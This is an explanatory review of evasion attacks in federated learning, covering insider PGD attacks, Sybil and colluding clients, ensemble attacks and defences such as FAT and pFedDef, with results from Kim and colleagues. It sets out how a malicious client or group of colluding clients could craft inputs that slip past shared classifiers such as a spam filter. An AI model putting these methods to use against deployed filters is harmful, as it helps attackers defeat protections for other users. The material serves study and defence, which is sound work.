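# Coordinated evasion attacks on federated learning: colluding clients, ensemble attacks and Sybil identities

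## Federated learning, evasion attacks and attackers with several clients

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stays on the devices holding it. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting update to a server. The server merges the updates into a better model and sends it back to the clients. Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri assistant both use this method, according to *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024).

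An evasion attack is a small change to an input that makes a trained model misclassify it. Federated learning helps the attacker because a malicious client finishes training with a model identical or close to everyone else's and can search it for weaknesses in private. Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023) named this an internal evasion attack in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*. An adversary who controls several clients may have several such models, along with several users' data and more influence over the training.

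Kim and colleagues illustrate the attack with a spam filter that many mail users train together. Each user's mail program is a client, and its data are the user's messages, labelled "spam" or "not spam". One user is a spammer who wants her messages to reach the others' inboxes.

### One round of training

The standard method is federated averaging (FedAvg), which comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Training goes in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random fraction $C$ of the clients and sends each of them the current model, a long list of weights $w_t$. Every chosen client $k$ then runs ordinary gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples: it goes through them a few times in small batches, and after each batch it moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error.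 It returns its new weights, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server averages what it gets back, giving more weight to clients with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples held by the clients in the sum. A user with 20,000 labelled messages has ten times as much weight in the average as a user with 2,000. The average becomes the starting model for the next round.

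Averaging the weights of neural networks works only if the networks started from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues got a poor result when they averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights. With shared starting weights, the averaged model performed better on the full training set than either of the two models. FedAvg therefore depends on giving every chosen client the same model at the start of each round, which means that any attacker among those clients also receives it.

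FedAvg produces one model for everybody, which can fit some clients badly when the data are non-i.i.d., meaning that their distributions differ from client to client. A dentist and a student, for example, receive different mail. Personalised federated learning gives each client its own model, related to the others. In the simplest version, each client trains the finished shared model a little further on its own data. In FedEM, a more elaborate version, the clients share several component models, which each client mixes in its own proportions. Purely local training is the extreme case, where every user builds a filter alone and shares nothing.

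### How an evasion attack works

The usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the yardstick attack. It repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The original input is $x$, its correct label is $y$, and $x^t$ is the altered input after $t$ steps. The model's weights are $\theta$. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct one, and its gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how fast the loss changes with each coordinate of the input. The attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry, and $\alpha$ is the step size.

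$S$ is the perturbation budget, the set of changes the attacker allows herself, and $\Pi_{x+S}$ projects the input back into the budget whenever a step takes it outside. The budget serves as a proxy for the requirement that a person not notice the change. It is usually a ball of some radius $\varepsilon$. An $\ell_\infty$ ball limits the change in each coordinate to $\varepsilon$. An $\ell_2$ ball limits the overall length of the change, so the attacker can alter a few coordinates a lot or many slightly. Kim and colleagues used ten steps of size 0.01 and an $\ell_2$ budget of 4.5.

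PGD's role rests on experimental evidence. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in many different places, but with nearly the same loss and no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, so a model trained to withstand PGD should also withstand other attacks of that kind. This is still a conjecture, and all the restarts used the model under attack. An adversary who has several models, but not the target's, has the different problem of choosing which gradient to follow.

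The spam filter is also a slightly awkward example for PGD, which adds a small real number to each coordinate of the input. This works for the pixels of a photograph, but a message consists of words. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues that is closest to spam filtering, the model classifies news articles from a numerical summary computed by the language model BERT. If PGD alters that summary, as the set-up suggests, a real attacker would still have to find a text that produces the altered summary.

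Two percentages describe the outcome of such experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and adversarial accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that it still classifies correctly. The defender wants both to be high. If a filter sorts 95 of 100 ordinary messages correctly but only 20 of 100 doctored ones, its clean accuracy is 95% and its adversarial accuracy is 20%. Adversarial accuracy means little without the attack's budget, because a large enough change defeats any model. It also needs to be read alongside clean accuracy, because a filter that is already wrong half the time can look robust when an attack has fewer correct classifications to spoil. In their transfer tests, Kim and colleagues measure clean accuracy on the victim's data but craft the attacks from the attacker's data, so the two figures come from different inputs.

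### Transfer, and what the attacker knows

The PGD formula requires $\theta$, the weights of the model under attack. An attacker who lacks them can run PGD on another model, called a surrogate, and hope that the result also fools the target. Such success is called transfer, and it is usually harder to achieve. One network that Mądry and colleagues hardened, trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs, kept 46% accuracy against an attacker who used the network's weights and more than 64% against transferred attacks.

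An attacker with the target's weights has white-box knowledge. One with no access to them has black-box knowledge, and grey-box knowledge lies between. Kim and colleagues match these terms to the ways of training:

| How the clients train | What a malicious client holds | Its knowledge of another client's model |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | The same weights as the victim | White-box |
| FedEM (personalised) | The same component models, without the victim's mixing proportions | Grey-box |
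| Local training only | A model of its own, built from its own data | Black-box |

With FedAvg, the spammer needs no transfer, because any message that gets past her copy of the filter gets past everyone else's. In the personalised system her filter is a good surrogate for the others, but with local training it may be a poor one. An outsider who took no part in the training has black-box knowledge in all three cases and must train a surrogate separately. The table shows a dilemma for the designer, since the sharing that makes a filter accurate also informs the attacker.

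*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) considers hiding the model from the clients that train it by running their share of the work inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor whose contents the device's owner cannot read. Many phones lack one, and existing ones may be too weak for training. The finished filter would need the same protection for as long as it runs on users' machines, and even then an attacker can often reconstruct a hidden model by querying it. It is therefore sensible to assume that attackers have white-box knowledge of a model that runs on their own devices.

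"Grey-box" has two meanings in this literature. Li and colleagues use it for an attacker who can inspect the shared model at a particular moment, possibly an old version, and they regard this as the most general case in federated learning. Kim and colleagues use it for an attacker whose model differs from the victim's. For evasion between personalised clients, the size of that difference matters more than the model's age.

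### During training or after it

Most research on malicious clients concerns poisoning, which corrupts the model during training. A malicious client can train on bad examples or false labels (data poisoning) or tamper directly with the update it sends (model poisoning). A backdoor attack is a selective kind of poisoning that leaves the model behaving normally except on inputs that contain a secret trigger.

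Our spammer could label thousands of junk messages "not spam" to make the filter worse for everyone, or she could teach it to pass any message with a certain odd phrase. She could also train honestly, wait for the finished filter, and rewrite her advertisement until her own copy of the filter lets it through. Only this last approach is an evasion attack. It leaves no trace in the training because she does it afterwards on her own machine, as Kim and colleagues point out. Robust aggregation, the family of server rules that limit outlying updates, doesn't help because she sends no malicious updates.

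Surveys sometimes misclassify evasion attacks. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) has a table that describes internal evasion as manipulating "internal training data". The attack studied by Kim and colleagues does not manipulate training data, and the survey's own text correctly places it at test time. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) gets the timing right but classes evasion as an outsider's attack, then cites the insider study under that heading. Its table classifies each attack by its typical form, which partly excuses the error. Li and colleagues discuss evasion in their chapter on attacks against privacy, although their overview table lists it among attacks on a model's usefulness. Such mistakes matter in practice because a defender who believes that internal evasion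 works through training data will inspect data and updates and find nothing wrong.

Attacks on training are distinct from evasion attacks, but an adversary can combine the two, for instance by sabotaging training to make later evasion easier.

### Compromised, colluding and Sybil clients

The terms "compromised client", "Sybil" and "colluding client" are often used interchangeably, but they mean different things. A compromised client is a real user's device that the adversary has taken over, for example with malware. A Sybil is one of several identities that a single adversary registers as if they were separate people. Colluding clients are clients that act for one adversary or on one plan. If the spammer opens fifty mail accounts, she has fifty Sybils, and they collude. If she breaks into fifty strangers' computers, those clients collude too, but none of them is a Sybil. Two spammers who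 each have one genuine account and share their filters collude without any Sybil or compromised client. Raj P V and colleagues list the Sybil attack as an example of collusion, which is fair, but not all collusion involves Sybils.

Whether an adversary's clients are compromised devices or fakes determines how many it can afford and what they contribute to the attack. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, found that poisoning research was divided between two assumptions. Some studies assume that the adversary compromises less than 1% of the clients, since breaking into real devices is expensive. Others assume that fake clients make up more than 10%, since one machine can emulate many phones with free software. The second assumption suits systems with weak protection, but large systems such as Gboard have defences against mass registration. Cao and Gong (2022),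 in *MPAF*, use cost to argue against relying on compromised devices, because an attack that needs a large share of them is not realistic in a system with millions of clients.

These proportions matter less for evasion, because a single client in a FedAvg system already has the full model. The data the clients hold matters more. A compromised device gives the attacker its owner's mail, while the fake clients that Mozaffari and colleagues describe have no real data. In a personalised system, fifty Sybils that train on the same invented messages would probably end up with nearly identical filters that are of little use to the attacker.

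The server can also be the culprit. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* warns that whoever controls it could simulate a crowd of fake clients, or keep picking devices already known to be compromised, and so fill a round with far more malicious clients than their share of the population. <br>

### What several clients can pool

An adversary who controls several clients gains from combining their models only if the models differ. In a FedAvg system, all the clients hold the same filter, so controlling ten of them gives the adversary no more models to work with than controlling one. Personalised filters each show something different about how the users' filters behave, and the adversary can combine them in an ensemble attack, which builds one adversarial example from several models at once. Kim and colleagues call this the inverse of personalisation, since with each additional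 model the adversary regains some of the reach that personalisation had taken away.

An attacker with several clients can also pool their data. With the mail of several users, the spammer could train a surrogate closer to what other users' filters have learned. The hybrid poisoning attack of Mozaffari and colleagues already pools data in a similar way. The adversary compromises a few real clients, trains a generative model on their combined data, and uses its synthetic examples to make a large number of fake clients more effective.

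An adversary's influence on training grows with the number of clients it controls. If all clients hold the same amount of data, an adversary with 10 of the 40 clients in a round contributes a quarter of the averaged update. Under plain FedAvg, even one client can wreck the model by sending an enormous update, but that is easy to notice. Several clients can instead send smaller updates that shift the model in the same direction, which is harder to notice.

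Positions in the system are the least obvious resource. Suppose the server draws a tenth of a very large population in each round. One client then sees the new model in 10% of the rounds, while an adversary with ten clients has at least one of them present in about 65% ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). That advantage ends once everyone receives the finished filter. An adversary who controls all but one of the clients in a round can also subtract her own contributions from the average and work out the remaining user's update.

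The attacker's position matters even more in vertical federated learning, where the participants hold different facts about the same people. Li and colleagues give the example of a bank and a telephone company in the same city. Each participant supplies its own part of every input, so the part an adversary can alter depends on which participant it corrupts.

An adversary can combine these resources, but experiments tend to test them separately. Kim and colleagues had three clients combine their perturbations at test time, and in a separate experiment had 10 of 40 clients scramble their training labels. They did not report an experiment in which the same adversary did both.

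## One malicious client against the others

Kim and colleagues (2023) measured what an adversary can do with one client. Their results are the natural baseline for judging what any coordinated attack gains from using several. A 2022 preprint of the paper, *pFedDef* by Kim, Singh and colleagues, reports an earlier round of the experiments, and several numbers changed between the two versions.

### The experiment

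The main tests use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Forty clients share the photographs, an average of at most 1,500 each, and train MobileNetV2, a compact image-recognition network. To make the data non-i.i.d., Kim and colleagues divide the ten classes at random among three groups and give each client a different mix of the groups. One client might have mostly ships and frogs, another mostly cats and lorries.

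Repeat tests use two other kinds of data. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the model predicts whether the person is smiling, is male, wears glasses and wears a hat, which makes 16 possible combinations. Its split across clients comes from a public benchmark and is more realistic than the artificial split for CIFAR-10. Fake News is the collection of news articles used in the experiment closest to spam filtering. A supplementary test uses 50 clients and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

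After training, one client takes inputs from its own test data, runs ten steps of PGD on its own model and sends the perturbed inputs to another client. The attack succeeds if the victim's model gives any wrong answer. For comparison, an outsider attacks the same victims using a separately trained model.

The attack's $\ell_2$ budget of 4.5 limits the change to a photograph no earlier than the ninth of ten steps, and it probably never limits the change to a news article. By the PGD formula, a step of size 0.01 moves each of the photograph's $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values by at most 0.01, so ten steps in the same direction would produce a change of length $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$. If the summary of an article has 768 numbers, as in the standard version of BERT, the length after ten steps is less than 2.8.

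How visible such a change is depends on how the program scales its inputs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 4.5, spread evenly over the photograph, shifts each value by about 21 of 255 brightness levels. Many programs first divide the pixels by their standard deviation, which for CIFAR-10 is roughly a quarter of the brightness range, so the same change shifts each value by only about five levels. A budget of 4.5 in one study may therefore be four times as large as a budget of 4.5 in another, and the two can't be compared until they are on the same scale. Comparisons within the study are still valid, because every training method faces the same attack.

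### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the average results. The last column divides the accuracy against an insider by the clean accuracy.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, insider | Adversarial accuracy, outsider | Insider ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93% | 0% | 2% | 0.00 |
| Local training | 38% | 33% | 38% | 0.87 |
| FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% | 0.17 |
| FAT (FedAvg with adversarial training) | 80% | 30% | 77% | 0.38 |
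| Local adversarial training | 30% | 28% | 28% | 0.93 |
| pFedDef (FedEM with adversarial training) | 66% | 48% | 62% | 0.73 |

The undefended methods show the expected trade-off between accuracy and robustness to attacks from other clients. FedAvg clients have the best model but no protection from one another. Clients that train alone are hard for another client to attack, but their models get most ordinary photographs wrong. FedEM falls between the two, though its 13% is barely better than guessing among ten classes.

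Surprisingly, an outsider does almost as well as an insider against plain FedAvg, leaving the victims with 2% accuracy. Taking part in the training gains the attacker next to nothing there, because anyone with a decent surrogate can fool the undefended model. Participation matters once the system has a defence. With FAT, the victims keep 77% accuracy against an outsider but only 30% against an insider. Testing FAT only against outsiders would therefore suggest that the problem was nearly solved.

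The order of the undefended methods looks reliable because it is the same in the preprint, with 38% for local training, 10% for FedEM and 0% for FedAvg. The clean accuracies are less consistent between versions. In the preprint, FedEM beat FedAvg on ordinary photographs by 84% to 81%, which supported the argument that personalisation improves accuracy. In the published version, FedAvg beat FedEM by 93% to 76%, so the later figures contradict that argument for CIFAR-10.

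### Why adversarial training works better against outsiders

Adversarial training means training on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Formally, it looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, the change $\delta$ within the budget $S$ that most increases the model's loss on a given input. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the inputs altered this way. In FAT, each client runs both parts on its own data, and the server averages the resulting weights as usual. In Kim and colleagues' tests, clients turn half of their data into adversarial examples with the same ten-step PGD that the attacker later uses.

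Adversarial training removes many of the weaknesses that the model would otherwise share with other models trained on similar photographs. An outsider's surrogate mostly helps her find those shared weaknesses, so her examples fail. The insider has the hardened model itself and can use its gradient to find the weaknesses that remain, which every other client's model also has. The outsider's 77% also depends on her surrogate, and she might do better if she trained it adversarially too.

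The gap is just as wide on the other datasets. On CelebA, FAT keeps 69% accuracy against the outsider and 18% against the insider. On Fake News, it keeps 61% against the outsider and 0% against the insider. The 61% equals its clean accuracy, so the outsider's attack had no measurable effect, which may reflect a poor surrogate as much as a good defence.

The number of PGD steps also matters. When Kim and colleagues gave the attacker more steps, accuracy fell for FedAvg and FedEM, fell less for FAT, and fell least for pFedDef among the federated methods. Clients that had trained alone were largely unaffected. *SAFE* (2026) describes a system for brain-computer interfaces that uses FAT with single-step adversarial examples, so that clients with little computing power can generate them. But multi-step attacks can often deceive adversarially trained models, and a malicious client can run as many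 steps as she likes.

### What the 60% gain means

The abstract of the 2023 paper reports that pFedDef is 60% more robust than federated adversarial training (FAT). This figure comes from the CIFAR-10 results against insiders, where accuracy is 48% with pFedDef and 30% with FAT. The same comparison gives a gain of about 94% on CelebA (35% versus 18%) and about 129% on CIFAR-100 (16% versus 7%). On Fake News, the ratio is undefined because FAT's accuracy is zero.

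The gain on CIFAR-10 is 18 percentage points. A 2022 workshop poster, *pFedDef* by Kim, Madaan and colleagues, gives the improvement over FAT as 17% for CIFAR-10 and 19% for CelebA, evidently also in percentage points. So "17%" and "60%" describe nearly the same result. The survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues repeats the 60% but describes it as an improvement over "standard approaches", although the comparison is with FAT, which is already a defence. A percentage gain over plain FedAvg can't be calculated, because FedAvg's figure is 0%.

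If the same figures held for the spam filter, it would misclassify 70 of 100 doctored messages with FAT and 52 with pFedDef. The spammer could make up the difference by sending about a third more messages, which would be a real but modest burden.

Dividing by clean accuracy changes the ranking. pFedDef has the highest raw figure at 48%, followed by local training at 33% and FAT at 30%. By the ratio, the two kinds of local training lead with 0.93 and 0.87, followed by pFedDef with 0.73 and FAT with 0.38. Local models lose little accuracy to the attack, but their accuracy is low to begin with. pFedDef's ratio is nearly double FAT's, a larger relative lead than in the raw figures. The ratio is only a rough correction, because a victim's model that has hardly seen the attacker's kind of photograph may misclassify it without any attack.

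Neither number includes pFedDef's loss of clean accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 is 14 points compared with FAT. If insiders doctor a share $p$ of all inputs, FAT classifies $0.80(1-p) + 0.30p$ of the inputs correctly and pFedDef $0.66(1-p) + 0.48p$. The two are equal at $p = 0.14/0.32$, or about 44%. Few systems face that many attacks. If only one input in a hundred is doctored, a successful attack has to do about 77 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake before pFedDef is the better choice. That may well be true of a medical or banking system but seems less likely for a spam filter.

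The case for pFedDef is stronger on the other two data sets. On CelebA, both defences have a clean accuracy of 78%. pFedDef protects better against insiders there, and its only disadvantage is weaker protection against outsiders (61% instead of 69%). On Fake News, pFedDef also has the higher clean accuracy, 79% against 61%. However, its adversarial accuracy varies widely between clients, with a standard deviation of 21 points on CelebA and 32 on Fake News, so the average is a poor guide to how safe a particular user is.

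### How FedEM mixes its component models

FedEM assumes that every client's data are a mixture of a few underlying distributions, which nobody knows in advance. For mail these might be something like office mail, shopping and newsletters, although the method finds its own groups and they need not match any topic a person would name. For each distribution $m$ the clients jointly train one component model $h_m$. Client $c$ then combines the components with its own proportions $\pi_{c,m}$, which add up to 1:

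$$h_c = \sum_{m} \pi_{c,m}\, h_m$$

Suppose two users' filters use the same three components, which give a message spam probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. The first user has the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so her filter computes $0.63 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.71$ and blocks the message. The second user has the proportions 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, so his filter computes 0.31 and lets the message through.

The clients have to learn the components and the proportions at the same time, and each depends on the other. FedEM therefore alternates between two steps, a procedure known as expectation-maximisation. First, each client uses the current components and proportions to estimate how likely each of its examples is to come from each distribution. Then it updates its proportions to match those estimates and trains each component, giving more weight to the examples that probably belong to it. The server averages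 each component separately across the clients and sends the results back.

FedEM alone protects so little because a malicious client already has all three components and lacks only the proportions in which the victim mixes them. If a change to the input fools all three components, it fools every mixture of them. If it fools only the component that dominates the attacker's own filter, it will work on users with a similar mix but may fail on the rest.

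The CIFAR-10 test suits FedEM rather well, because Kim and colleagues build the clients' data from three distributions and then set FedEM to find three. With real data, the number of distributions isn't known in advance. The CelebA results are therefore better evidence that the method works outside conditions made for it.

### pFedDef step by step

pFedDef adds adversarial training to FedEM. The system first sets a target share $G$ of adversarial examples in the training data, and each client $c$ reports a limit $R_c$, the largest share it has the computing power to produce. A phone on battery might report 0.2, and a desktop computer 0.7. Training then goes as follows:

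1. Every $Q$ rounds, the system assigns each client an actual share $F_c$, which may not exceed $R_c$.
2. Each client turns that share of its data into adversarial examples, using PGD on its own current mixed model.
3. The clients run ordinary rounds of FedEM on the altered data until the next update.

Because each client attacks its own mixture, the clients harden the components against somewhat different attacks.

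The first step contains the part that Kim and colleagues call robustness propagation, in which clients with computing power to spare make up for those without. It chooses the shares that come closest to solving

$$\min_{F}\ \sum_{m} \left|\, \sum_{c} F_c\, |D_c|\, \pi_{c,m} \;-\; G \sum_{c} |D_c|\, \pi_{c,m} \right| \quad \text{with } F_c \le R_c$$

Here $|D_c|$ is the number of examples client $c$ has. The first sum counts the adversarial examples that the clients produce for distribution $m$, and the second term is the number needed to meet the target. (The printed formula is unclear about where the sum over clients ends, but this reading fits the accompanying explanation.) The system starts by giving each client the target share, or its limit if that is lower. It then randomly picks clients with spare capacity and raises their shares in small increments until the total shortfall stops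 shrinking.

For example, two clients might have 100 examples each, all from one distribution, with a target of 0.5 and limits of 0.2 and 0.7. Meeting the target requires 100 adversarial examples. Without propagation, the first client makes 20 and the second makes 50, for a total of 70. With propagation, the second client makes 70, its limit, for a total of 90. The clients can't make the last 10 because both are at their limits.

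If the two clients' data came from different distributions, the second client could not help the first. Each distribution would have a target of 50, which the second client already produces for its own. Going up to 70 would overshoot that target by 20 without reducing the first client's shortfall of 30, so the procedure stops at 50. A user with a weak phone and unusual mail therefore stays poorly protected.

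On CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues varied the number of clients with a limit of 0.7, while the others could produce nothing. Propagation raised adversarial accuracy most when few clients had resources, and clean accuracy stayed about the same. In an earlier test on CelebA, Kim, Madaan and colleagues tightly limited 36 of the 40 clients (*Grey-Box Defense for Personalized Federated Learning*). Propagation raised adversarial accuracy from 12% to 27% but lowered clean accuracy from 62% to 52%. Perhaps the four remaining clients had to train on so many adversarial examples that this degraded the shared components.

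Propagation also relies on honest clients, because whoever computes the shares must trust them to report their limits truthfully and do the work. That party also needs every client's mixing proportions, which are the only information a malicious client lacks about its victims.

The scheme requires a manageable amount of extra computation. One PGD step takes roughly as much computation per example as one step of ordinary training, so turning half of the data into adversarial examples with ten steps each is equivalent to about five extra passes over the data, once every $Q$ rounds. Kim and colleagues found little further gain from a target share above 0.3 or from more than five steps, and those settings would reduce the extra computation to one and a half passes. Updating the adversarial examples less often raised clean accuracy. It also improved robustness up to a point, since very frequent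 changes to the training data left the model no time to adapt, but reduced it beyond that point.

### Measuring how far apart two models are

pFedDef is supposed to work by making the clients' models differ where it matters for an attack. Kim and colleagues check this with two measures. Inter-boundary distance, which they take from earlier work by Tramèr and colleagues, starts from an input $x$ that both models classify correctly and moves away from it in a fixed direction $d$. For a model $h$, let $N_d(h,x)$ be the distance at which the answer changes. The inter-boundary distance between models $h$ and $h'$ is the difference between the two:

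$$I_d(h, h', x) = \left| N_d(h, x) - N_d(h', x) \right|$$

Suppose the attacker's model changes its answer when an input is moved 3 units, and the victim's model changes its answer at 3.5 units. The distance between their decision boundaries is 0.5, and moving the input 4.5 units fools both models. If the victim's model changes its answer only at 20 units, the distance is 17 and the attack fails.

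The direction can be legitimate or adversarial. The legitimate direction points towards the nearest real example of another class, so a small distance means that the models' boundaries between, say, cats and dogs are in about the same place. The adversarial direction points towards an adversarial example, and a small distance means that attacks are likely to transfer.

Gradient alignment compares the directions in which two models' losses rise fastest at the same input. PGD follows these directions. Despite the name, a higher value here means less agreement, and identical models score 0. The values are consistent with an angle in radians, in which case pFedDef's 0.85 would be about 49 degrees.

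| CIFAR-10, after adversarial training | Legitimate distance | Adversarial distance | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pFedDef | 8.81 | 32.7 | 0.85 |
| Local adversarial training | 26.6 | 33.3 | 1.29 |

These figures support the explanation. In the adversarial direction, pFedDef models are about as far apart as models trained without any exchange between clients, so they no longer share the same weaknesses. In the legitimate direction they are only a third as far apart, so they still classify ordinary inputs similarly.

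Kim and colleagues report that pFedDef raises both the adversarial distance and the gradient measure compared with plain FedEM. The preprint gives FedEM a legitimate distance of 9.26 and an adversarial distance of 10.0. If those values carried over to the later experiments, pFedDef would have tripled the adversarial distance and left the legitimate one almost unchanged.

Inter-boundary distance is a less reliable guide than this suggests. The preprint also tests models that sort users into five groups based on MovieLens film ratings. The local models have an adversarial distance of 10.21 and the FedEM models 0.10, yet attacks work about equally well on both, leaving 12% and 10% accuracy respectively. A large average distance may come from a few inputs where one model's boundary is very far away, even if both boundaries are within the attacker's reach on other inputs.

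### Uneven data and local tuning

If differences between models protect the clients, the protection should depend on how much their data differ. Kim and colleagues compared a very uneven split of CIFAR-10 with a more even one. With the more even split, FedEM lost both clean accuracy and robustness to insiders, while FAT gained clean accuracy but lost robustness. This fits the finding in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) that attacks transfer less well when data are heterogeneous.

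pFedDef went the other way and became more robust on the more even split, although its clean accuracy fell. Difference between the models can't be the whole explanation, then. A likely further reason is that when clients have similar data, the adversarial examples one of them trains on resemble the attacks that another will face.

Local tuning, in which clients train the finished model further on their own data, made FAT clients more robust to one another's attacks. Their robustness rose with the number of tuning rounds and eventually reached levels similar to pFedDef's, but their clean accuracy later fell because the models began to overfit the clients' small data sets. FedEM gained some robustness from tuning, and pFedDef gained hardly any.

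This weakens the case for pFedDef itself, since a system that already runs FAT could get much of the benefit by adding a few rounds of tuning. It still supports the broader idea that adversarial training protects better against insiders when the clients' models also differ. Kim and colleagues ran the tuning tests only on CIFAR-10, the dataset on which pFedDef loses the most clean accuracy.

### Where the result stands in 2026

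The evidence for pFedDef comes from a single group of four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote the workshop papers, the preprint, the published paper and the accompanying software. Other researchers have since tested some of the ideas behind it, with different models and attacks.

Studies disagree on whether federated learning is more open to such attacks than ordinary centralised training. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* reports that federated systems resist transferred attacks better, while Fan and Chen (2026), in *Towards Robust Personalized Federated Learning*, report that the common personalised methods resist them worse. These results can both be right because the malicious client in the earlier study uses its data to train a substitute model, whereas in the later one it exploits its own personalised model, which is closely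 related to the victim's. Fan and Chen's result agrees with the 13% that Kim and colleagues found for FedEM, and is the closest there is to independent confirmation that personalisation alone is not a defence. Their remedy combines random noise on the inputs with two changes to the training objective. They describe their work as the first systematic study of adversarial threats in personalised systems, but this overlooks the earlier experiments.

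Defences still usually start with adversarial training. In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) build theirs on the observation that robustness, like an attack, can transfer from one model to another, an effect that pFedDef's robustness propagation also relies on. They turned to adversarial examples because they think poisoning attacks need an unrealistic share of malicious clients to do much damage.

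Some later work also gives each client its own hardened model, mostly through fine-tuning. *Sylva* argues that FAT produces one general model that fits clients with different data poorly. Its clients instead adapt a large pre-trained model using adversarial examples and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. *Lorica* (2025) also uses fine-tuning to give clients personalised robustness. This fine-tuning is closer to the local tuning that did so well in the 2023 experiments than to FedEM's mixture of components.

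The move to pre-trained models makes the 2023 numbers harder to apply. Kim and colleagues' outsider had to train a surrogate separately. If all the clients start from a pre-trained model that anyone can download, the outsider also has most of the victim's weights, and her attacks may come much closer to an insider's than the 77% and 30% for FAT suggest.

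## Three colluding clients combining their perturbations

Ensemble attacks rely on the theory that an input that fools several models will probably fool another. For example, three spammers with personalised filters could look for a message that gets past all three, then send it to a fourth user. Kim and colleagues tested this kind of attack with up to three clients and found that the extra clients strengthened it against FedEM but not against pFedDef. The result is harder to interpret than it looks, because a single FedEM client already holds everything the three attackers pooled.

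### Two ways to combine models

Suppose $n$ colluders hold models with losses $L_1, \dots, L_n$ and want to alter the same input $x$. Each can run PGD on its own model, and they can then average the finished perturbations:

$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i$$

Alternatively, they can look for one perturbation that raises all the losses together, with weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1:

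$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, L_i(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Averaging takes little coordination because the colluders exchange only their finished perturbations, but they don't test the average against any of the models. If each of three perturbations barely gets a message past one filter and has no effect on the other two, the average has only a third of the effect needed on each filter and may fail on all three. Joint optimisation computes every model's gradient at the current altered input, so it can adjust the perturbation at each step.

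In the joint version, attackers can combine the models' losses (as above), their predicted probabilities, or the raw scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* lists all three in its 2024 review of earlier work. It also reports that attacks transfer better with more models in the ensemble, and better still when the models differ in architecture and gradients.

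### Results on separately trained models

The idea goes back to Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They took five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and picked 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Each network in turn served as the target, and the other four formed the ensemble. The attack worked on the ensemble's averaged probabilities. To push the input towards a chosen label $y^*$, for example, it minimised

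$$-\log \sum_{i} \alpha_i\, J_i(x^*)_{y^*}$$

where $J_i(x^*)_{y^*}$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to that label. The table shows the target's accuracy when any wrong answer counts as a success.

| Target | Accuracy, one surrogate | Accuracy, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 19–39% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 13–38% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 17–34% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 19–21% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 5–18% | 5% |

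The ensemble also needed smaller changes, about 17 brightness levels out of 255 compared with about 23 for a single surrogate. The paper's text puts the single-surrogate figures at 12% or more, but its table includes lower ones. Against GoogLeNet, the best single surrogate did as well as the ensemble.

Ensembles made a bigger difference when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. With one surrogate, the target gave the chosen label for at most 4% of the photographs; with four, it did so for 11% to 46%, depending on the network. A spam filter has only two labels, so any misclassified spam message gets the label the spammer wants, and this extra benefit of ensembles disappears.

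How the models are combined matters as much as how many there are. When Liu and colleagues took a single large step along the ensemble's gradient instead of optimising over 100 iterations, the target model was still 19% to 23% accurate, although both methods changed the photographs by about the same amount.

Kim and colleagues took their ensemble attack from *Ensemble adversarial black-box attacks against deep learning systems* (Hang, Han and colleagues, 2020). That study used one, three or five surrogates, combined one after another or in parallel, on handwritten digits and traffic signs. According to its software page, *Ensemble Adversarial Attack* by HangJie720, the number and diversity of the surrogates are important factors, and the attacks still worked against adversarially trained targets.

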